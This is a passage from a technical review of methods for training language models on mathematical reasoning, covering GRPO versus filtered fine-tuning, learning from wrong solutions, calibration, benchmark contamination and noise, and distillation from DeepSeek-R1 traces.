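With unlimited fresh samples, penalising wrong solutions would therefore teach the model nothing beyond what it learns from rewarding correct ones. A good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, which matters because researchers usually draw only a few solutions per question and often take several training steps on the same batch.

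Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model, trains a second network of similar size to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the success of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each question and uses the group's average score as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation. Solution $i$, with score $r_i$, gets the weight

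$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

which applies to all its tokens. GRPO also clips the ratio $\rho$ and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

Suppose the model solves a question in 2 of 8 attempts. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each correct solution gets a weight of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The table shows the weights for other results.

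| Correct attempts out of 8 | Filtering: correct | Filtering: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | – | 0 | – |

GRPO thus reinforces rare successes and penalizes rare failures. It does not train on questions that the model always or never solves, whereas filtering still trains on those the model always solves.

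### Which difference matters

*DeepSeekMath* compared the methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Online RFT, which takes new samples from the current model as training proceeds, did about as well as ordinary RFT at first and clearly better later. This fits the explanation that ordinary RFT's samples become stale, since the current model and the original one are nearly the same at the start. GRPO did better than both forms of RFT.

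The second comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative weights. Online RFT used a rule to mark each answer right or wrong, but GRPO used a trained reward model to give each solution a graded score. GRPO's advantage could come from the negative weights, the graded scores or the scaling within each group. In a further run, a reward model that scored each step led to better results than one that scored only whole solutions.

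In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues removed this difference by using the same right-or-wrong score for every method. They trained two open models on questions from a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four attempts per question. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks: OlympiadBench, a 500-question subset of MATH, and problems from the Minerva project.

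| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT (a form of online RFT) | correct solutions | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ (RAFT with clipped ratios) | correct solutions | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce (policy gradient, scores of +1 and −1) | all solutions | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | all solutions | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | all solutions | 56.3% | 28.4% |
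| Reinforce-Rej | all solutions to questions with mixed results | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ trained only on correct solutions and came within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other. Correcting for stale samples made a larger difference, adding 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama with clipped ratios, but without clipping the correction made RAFT worse.

Wrong solutions did have some use. RAFT++, which trains only on correct solutions, learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds of sampling, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ model, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen quickly. Training on correct solutions alone makes the model concentrate on the approaches it already favors, so it stops finding new ones. Loosening the upper limit on the ratio kept the entropy higher and improved RAFT++ in the later stages.

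Xiong and colleagues then added parts of GRPO to Reinforce one at a time on the Llama model. Dropping questions on which every attempt had failed helped most. Every attempt at such a question scores −1, so training makes all of them less likely, with no correct answer to reinforce. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores hardly mattered. They concluded that GRPO works mainly by ignoring these questions.

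One of their results does not fit this explanation well. Subtracting the group average also gives every solution to an all-wrong question a weight of zero, yet doing only this did not improve the training score and made the model drift further from its starting point. Dropping all-wrong questions clearly helps when the penalties are crude, but it may not explain all of GRPO's advantage.

Others have since made the filter explicit. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards questions on which the attempts are all right or all wrong, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopted it for training on mathematics. According to *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), research on models that handle both images and text has attributed reinforcement learning's advantage on unfamiliar tasks to the same emphasis on questions with mixed results. In that research, supervised fine-tuning on questions filtered by difficulty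 could beat GRPO.

Developers also combine the two approaches. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* first used reinforcement learning, then sampled four solutions per question from the resulting model and kept about a million that passed its filters. It then retrained the model from its pretraining checkpoint on these solutions and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning. The paper describes reinforcement learning as good at sharpening reasoning but too compute-intensive to apply to so many questions.

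### Finding the step that went wrong

A solution with a wrong answer can still contain good steps, and penalising the whole solution penalises those too. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues tested a finer-grained method using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

When they paired correct and wrong solutions at random, the student did no better than after supervised fine-tuning on the closed models' solutions. They then cut off each wrong solution at its worst step. To find that step, they had the model continue the solution several times from each step and recorded how often it still reached the right answer.

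In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, so she still needs $5. Suppose a wrong solution calculates that Betty has $50, then that her grandparents give her $30, and then adds 15 and 30 to get a total of $45. Continuations might succeed 80% of the time after the first two steps, but only 5% after the third. The change in the success rate is the step's advantage, which is −75 points for the third step. The training pair contrasts a correct solution with the wrong one up to and including that step, so training penalizes a text that ends at the mistake.

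With this method, the student did as well as if it had trained on eight times as many synthetic problems and solutions, compared with twice as many for RFT. The factor of eight leaves out the considerable compute needed to generate the continuations. Setlur and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage.

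These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, who suspected that marking only the final answer right or wrong gives too little information to make good use of failures. Training on pairs of whole solutions also did poorly in their experiments, where repeated DPO brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 48.8%, below every other method they tried on it. Wrong solutions seem to be much more useful when the training method can identify where the mistake is.

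### Learning from mistakes without penalties

Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, kept ordinary supervised fine-tuning but added mistakes to the training text. Their method, TrajFusion, joins one or more wrong attempts to a correct solution, with a short fixed remark after each wrong attempt to mark the change of approach. The student learns to predict the whole sequence, including the mistakes.

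The mistakes come from a teacher model, which makes 16 attempts at each question. If a share $r$ of them is wrong and the wrong ones give $u$ different answers, TrajFusion includes

$$k = \min(k_{\max}, \lfloor \alpha\, r\, u \rfloor)$$

wrong attempts, where $\alpha$ and $k_{\max}$ are settings. With $\alpha = 1$, a question on which half the attempts fail with four different answers gets two. A question that the teacher always solves gets none, which is plain RFT.

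The comparison with RFT used the same questions and the same correct solutions. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Student | Training examples | RFT | TrajFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 29.5% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100,000 | 48.5% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 56.2% | 59.1% |

Variety also mattered among the wrong attempts. With their number held constant, choosing attempts with different answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for attempts that repeated the most common wrong answer.

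However, TrajFusion's examples are longer, so its students trained on more text. They also learned to make a second attempt within one answer, and their answers were longer than the RFT students', at least early in training. Deng and colleagues did not test RFT with more correct solutions added to each example to match the length, which would show how much of the gain comes from the mistakes. The mistakes are also the teacher's, so the student may be learning to correct errors it would not have made.

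### Confidence after self-training

Training only on correct solutions might also make a model overconfident, since it never sees an example of failure. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, tested this by asking models whether their own answers were correct and taking the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

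$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\, \big| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall into bin $m$. If a model is 90% confident of all its answers and gets 60% right, the error is 0.3.

Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds of STaR-style self-training on MATH and compared this with their own method, EpiCaR, which also uses wrong solutions to teach self-assessment. In EpiCaR, the model trains on its correct solutions as usual and also learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given solution is right. The table shows the calibration error on MATH.

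| Model | Before training | After self-training | After EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Self-training sharply increased calibration error in only one of the six models Yeom and colleagues tested, though they describe the calibration cost as significant. Even that model, Qwen3 4B, became much better calibrated on GSM8K, where its error fell from 0.364 to 0.099.

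The case for EpiCaR is stronger, at least for models of 3 billion parameters or more. In all four such models, it had lower calibration error on MATH than plain self-training and slightly higher accuracy. It made calibration worse in the two smallest models. Part of its advantage is expected, because EpiCaR trains models on the same question that is used to test them. Better self-assessment can still save computation. With votes weighted by the model's confidence, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with EpiCaR needed only 10 attempts per question to match the accuracy that plain self-training reached with 30.

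## Checks for memorised tests and noisy scores, from 2024

A model may answer a test question correctly because the question was in its training data. The GSM8K and MATH test questions have been public since 2021, and most of the scores reported so far come from those two sets. From 2024, several groups wrote new questions or altered old ones to see how much of the gains would remain. Others measured how much scores vary by chance, which on small tests is often more than the improvements researchers were announcing.

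### How test questions get into training data

Pretraining text is the hardest source to control, because developers collect it from the web in bulk and many websites copy benchmark questions. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) describes a search for problems from MATH-500, a popular 500-question subset of the MATH test, in the training corpus of OLMo-2, an open model whose developer also publishes its data. Of the problems, 219 were long enough to provide a 25-word passage from the middle, and the corpus contained that passage for 77 of them. A match of that length is very unlikely to happen by chance. Most developers of open models publish only the weights, so outsiders can't search their training data in the same way.

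Fine-tuning sets can contain test questions too, since developers often combine problems from many sources. *CROP* (2026), which introduces a distillation method, reports that seven MATH-500 problems appeared word for word among its 16,594 training examples. An eighth differed by a single sign, with $z^4 - z^2 + 1 = 0$ in place of $z^4 + z^2 + 1 = 0$. The researchers dropped all eight from the test, which can change a score by at most 1.6 points.

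A language model that rewrites a training question may produce a paraphrase of a test question, which a search for shared wording will miss. Toshniwal and colleagues removed such paraphrases from their new questions.

### GSM1k: writing the test again

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, which supplies training data, had people write a new version of GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They kept the new test, GSM1k, private so that it could not leak.

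Each annotator saw three GSM8K questions with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that many steps, without help from a language model. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the question if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 questions, 1,419 passed this check. After a further audit, the team removed questions until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

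GSM1k seems to match GSM8K closely. Annotators who saw four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k question 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k questions in the same time, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

Yi-6B-Chat, an open chatbot, dropped the most on the new questions, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families also scored lower. Frontier models barely changed; GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%. Either their developers kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models reason well enough that having seen GSM8K makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

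Several of the models had special training in mathematics. The table compares four of them with their base models, using scores that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Gain over base on GSM8K | Gain over base on GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 43.5 | 39.0 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6.4 | 42.4 | 35.0 |
| Xwin-Math-7B | 55.2% | 49.2% | 6.0 | 41.1 | 37.6 |
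| Xwin-Math-70B | 80.6% | 77.2% | 3.4 | 25.4 | 22.8 |

These drops are among the largest in the study, yet 83% to 91% of each model's gain over its base model carried over to questions that could not have been in its training data. The study tested version 1.0 of the Xwin-Math models, which is probably earlier than the version Li and colleagues used to reach 82.6%. It did not include MetaMath.

The drop from GSM8K to GSM1k depends partly on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples, the drop for Xwin-Math-70B shrank to 0.5 points, while Math-Shepherd's stayed above 7. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, the model that wrote the solutions for DART-Math, scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k with the standard prompt, presumably because the marking program could not extract most of its answers. With the other prompt it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, a drop of 6.4 points.

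To test whether memorisation explains the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would reproduce the GSM8K test set. They took the log-probability that the model gives to the text of an example and divided it by the number of characters $c$:

$$\frac{1}{c} \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Models with a higher value tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean identical rankings). Leaked questions therefore probably explain only part of the drops. The highest and lowest values belonged to two versions of the same model, Mixtral 8x22B, whose drops were nearly equal. Math-Shepherd had a fairly low value despite its large drop. It was trained with a reward model that scores each step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about the correct solutions. Developers can also overfit to a test without training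 on it, by collecting similar questions or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

Even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, dropped 6 points but still solved half of GSM1k, close to LLaMA-2-70B's 54.4%.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Altering existing questions is an easier way to get unseen ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. It also introduced harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version called NoOp with a clause that should not affect the answer. In one NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted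 the five smaller kiwis and got 185.

The table shows some of their results. Mathstral is an open model with special training in mathematics.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 57.4% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
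| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. The model became slightly better at such questions but worse at questions with two extra conditions.

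Adding conditions is a weak test of memorisation, because longer problems leave more room for mistakes, as Li and colleagues' formula for accuracy per step implies. The dispute has been mostly about the other two changes.

Desi Ivanova and two co-authors raised the first statistical objections in an ICLR blog post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so a 6-point drop could easily be due to chance. The new numbers also tended to be bigger. One original question is about 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in that template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers had stayed near their original size. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although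 it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that lets difficulty vary by template. Only 8 models' scores changed significantly, and accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in 4 of those. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. With only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points might not be statistically significant, so their result does not rule out a drop in the other 12 models.

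Mirzadeh and colleagues concede their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their published table, the base and chat versions of Gemma 7B differ by 17 points on the original questions but have exactly the same score on the changed ones, which looks like a copying error.

The drop on irrelevant clauses is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from ambiguous questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and scores dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was truly irrelevant, and 117 questions passed. One rejected clause gives an item's sale price from last month, which a reasonable reader might use. On the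 remaining questions, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that newer models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause. It is weaker evidence about the original drop, because a language model selected the questions and may have kept those that are easy for language models. A second model, using the same labels, would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, though scores on its selection did not drop significantly either.

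### What 30 questions can measure

By 2025, many researchers had moved to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 new questions a year. One question is worth 3.3 points. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 30$ is $\sqrt{0.25/30} = 0.091$, or about 9 points. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 68%. The standard error near 50% is 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on GSM8K.

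This error has two sources. Random sampling changes a model's answers from run to run, and averaging over many runs removes that part. The choice of questions also affects the score, and more runs do not help with that. If a model always solves the same 15 of 30 questions and never solves the others, it scores exactly 50% on every run, but its score on next year's exam could still be different.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the random sampling). Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Other details also affected the scores.

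- Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points.
- The same model scored up to 8 points differently on different computing clusters.
- One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.
- Leaving out the prompt format that a fine-tuned model expects lowered its score, as did cutting off long answers.

They recommend averaging at least ten runs on a test this small.

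They then retested published models under the same conditions. The Open-RS developers had applied reinforcement learning to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, the three versions of Open-RS scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original model, a difference well within the noise. Of the models trained with reinforcement learning from that same original, only DeepScaleR clearly improved across the benchmarks.

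AIME 2025 was a newer test. The first three models in the table were fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and the others were trained with reinforcement learning. Gains are in points over the model each one started from.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | traces | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| OpenThinker | traces | 18.2 | 18.7 |
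| s1.1 | traces | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| LIMR | reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The gains from distillation carried over fully to the 2025 exam. DeepSeek released R1-Distill-Qwen in January 2025, before the exam took place, so the model cannot have memorised the questions. The gains of LIMR and Oat-Zero disappeared on that exam, which Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But both models could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, compared with 32,768 for most of the others, and the 2025 questions were harder, so the short limit may have hidden some real improvement.

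### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Some researchers found in 2025 that reinforcement learning improved a model even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that this happened mostly with the Qwen2.5 models, on MATH-500, AIME and another contest, and seldom with Llama. It argues that Qwen2.5's pretraining text contained the test questions, so conclusions from these scores may be unreliable. The paper introduces RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which no model can have memorised. However, long sums test only a small part of what competition problems require.

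A simple check for memorisation is to show a model the start of a problem and see whether it can recite the rest. According to *How Much Is Left Matters*, when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them exactly. Two students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both built on Qwen2.5-Math models, could complete almost none. Distillation may have removed the ability to recite the questions while leaving the advantage of having seen them, but nobody has tested this directly. A student that can't recite a test may therefore still be contaminated.

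This affects many comparisons of training methods. For example, Xiong and colleagues' results on Llama 3.2 3B are safer to rely on than those on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though GRPO had only a small lead on both models.

### Audits and replacement tests in 2026

Developers of distillation methods now often publish an overlap check. *LARK* (2026) compares 5,000 candidate training problems with 811 test questions, including all of MATH-500, and reports no exact matches. For 31 of the harder MATH-500 problems, it reports near matches, such as two questions that ask for the same algebraic operation on different quadratics, but it counts none of these as leaks. A check like this can't detect test questions that the student model saw in pretraining, because it covers only the fine-tuning data.

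An exam that took place after training ended avoids both problems. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), in which a model learns from its own majority answers, reports results on AIME 2026, which is newer than the training data of every model involved. Majority-vote accuracy moved in the same direction as on the older tests. This is reassuring, but the test had only 29 questions, after one with disputed wording was excluded.

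MATH, like GSM8K, can no longer be used to tell strong models apart. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen scored 94.1% on MATH-500, missing about 30 of the 500 questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* lists FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of expert-level questions, among the harder tests. But Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September.

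The yearly AIME remains useful for small open models. Pooling the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams would reduce the standard error for a model scoring near 50% from 9 points to about 5. But for a model trained in 2026, only the newest 30 questions have a good chance of being unseen.

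## Training on long reasoning traces after DeepSeek-R1, 2025 to 2026

Most solutions in the training sets described so far are a few lines to a few hundred tokens long and go straight from the question to the answer. In 2025, developers began training open models on traces of several thousand tokens, in which a model checks its own steps, abandons an approach that fails and tries another. OpenAI's closed model o1 had shown in 2024 that such traces could improve reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model, then provided traces that anyone could train on.

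### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a closed model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before each answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74.4% of the AIME 2024 questions in a single attempt, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. On MATH, o1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o 60.3%. In training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to change its approach when one was not working. Its accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think about each question.

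Many short attempts cannot replace one long attempt. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score to only 13.4%. Each attempt is generated independently, so it cannot build on or correct the others.

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning traces, partly for competitive reasons. Other developers knew that long traces worked but had no raw traces from o1 to train on.

### How DeepSeek built its training set

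The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems, about the same as o1, and users could read its reasoning traces. DeepSeek had first applied GRPO to its base model, rewarding only a correct final answer and the right format. During this training, the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the responses grew to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But the resulting traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, one of which required a large set of readable examples. It later trained smaller models on the same set.

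*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built the set by rejection sampling. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several responses to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. If a program could not check an answer, the company's chat model DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, and DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation.

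The 395,000 mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens each, about 26 times as long as the plain solutions in OpenMathInstruct-2. The set contains around 4.3 billion tokens in total.

In one example, the solver must find the positive integer $n$ for which a certain minimum, $S_n$, is also an integer. The trace derives $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, remarks that this "seems too simplified", and goes back over the derivation. Writing $m$ for the value of $S_n$, it then gets

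$$(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289.$$

The model writing the trace rejects the factors 17 and 17 because they would make $n$ zero. The factors 1 and 289 give $m = 145$ and $n = 12$. The model then puts 12 back into the formula and confirms that $\sqrt{21025}$ is 145. An ordinary worked solution would leave out the second look at the derivation, so a student trained on ordinary solutions gets no examples of rechecking.

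### The distilled students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on the whole set for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. The table compares their scores with those of GPT-4o and R1. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
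| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

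The smallest student model easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, so long traces evidently do not make up for missing knowledge.

On AIME, most of the gain from increasing model size came below 14 billion parameters. Going from 14 to 32 billion added 2.9 points, less than one question is worth, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. Qwen models thus seem to be better starting points for competition mathematics than Llama models. The two smallest Qwen students also started from versions with extra mathematical pretraining. Leaked test questions make the Qwen students' MATH-500 scores less reliable, but the 7-billion-parameter student's gains held up on AIME 2025.

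### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in total. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on R1's traces. It also scored 2.7 points lower than the student on MATH-500 and 7.1 points lower on GPQA. DeepSeek concluded that distillation improves small models more and takes less compute, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

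Distillation takes little compute only if the teacher model already exists. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on R1 and its predecessor, not counting pretraining, and 5,000 of these went to creating the fine-tuning data. The comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning does not cover a combination of the two, because the reinforcement learning run started from a base model with no examples of long traces. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled models further, but left this to others.

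Small models seem especially hard to improve with reinforcement learning alone. In DeepSeek's early trials, two models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no real progress on AIME and started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B, which was pretrained on much more mathematics, did improve. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the chat version of the same model, but this was still less than half the distilled 7B student's score.

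### OpenThoughts: what makes a good set of traces

DeepSeek released the students but not the 800,000 examples, so others had to build their own sets. Some, such as s1 and LIMO, contain only about a thousand hand-picked problems. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find which choices matter when building a larger set. For each experiment they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They settled one choice at a time and used R1 to write the traces, except when they were comparing teachers. The mathematics scores below are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a contest easier than AIME, and have standard errors of about one point.

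The source of the questions made a large difference. Training on questions that a language model had written for OpenMathInstruct-2 gave a mathematics score of 58.8%, compared with 58.5% for human-written questions from the NuminaMath collection and 38.6% for the lowest-ranked of the 21 sources. Choosing the questions that drew the longest answers from a language model, a rough sign of difficulty, raised the eight-test average by about another 4 points compared with choosing at random.

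Combining many sources of questions did not help. Training on code questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3% across eight tests, compared with 36.4% for the best 16 sources. Guha and colleagues concluded that quality matters more than variety. But each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, so the experiment cannot show how more variety would affect scores at equal quality.

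They also compared asking many questions once with asking fewer questions several times. At 16 answers per question, a set of this size needs only about 2,000 questions. For science, 16 answers per question gave an average of 36.2%, compared with 35.0% for one. For mathematics, four answers per question worked best and 16 came second. Toshniwal and colleagues had found that more questions helped a great deal with short solutions, but their student was a base model. The student here had already been fine-tuned and may mainly have needed to learn how to reason at length.

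The most surprising result concerns answer filtering, which nearly every method since STaR has relied on. Guha and colleagues generated twice as many answers as they needed and tried several ways of choosing which half to keep.

| How they chose the answers to mathematics questions | Student's mathematics score |
|---|---|
| kept all 63,200 | 65.6% |
| random half | 64.8% |
| removed answers with long paragraphs | 64.5% |
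| shortest answers | 63.7% |
| answers that a GPT model judged correct | 61.4% |

No filter beat choosing traces at random, and filtering for correct answers did worse. Checking answers probably removes many of the hardest questions along with the mistakes, and a trace with a wrong answer may still contain thousands of tokens of useful work. This result applies to traces from a strong teacher. A weak student training on its own attempts makes far more mistakes, and the answer key is its only source of new information.

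Guha and colleagues combined their best choices in a set of 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 are mathematical. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, while DeepSeek's 7B student scored 51.3% and 38.0% on the same tests. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence because they had kept that exam out of their experiments. They also report a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA, but much of it may come from differences in testing. They measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2%, far below the 49.1% that DeepSeek reported.

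Reinforcement learning improved the distilled students, as DeepSeek had predicted. Other developers used it to train AceReason and Skywork-OR1 from DeepSeek's 7B student, and the two models scored 50.7% and 47.3% on AIME 2025 in these tests.

### Choosing a teacher

Guha and colleagues also tested three teachers on the same mathematics questions.

| Teacher | Student's mathematics score | Student's average on all eight tests |
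|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.6% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0% | 30.6% |

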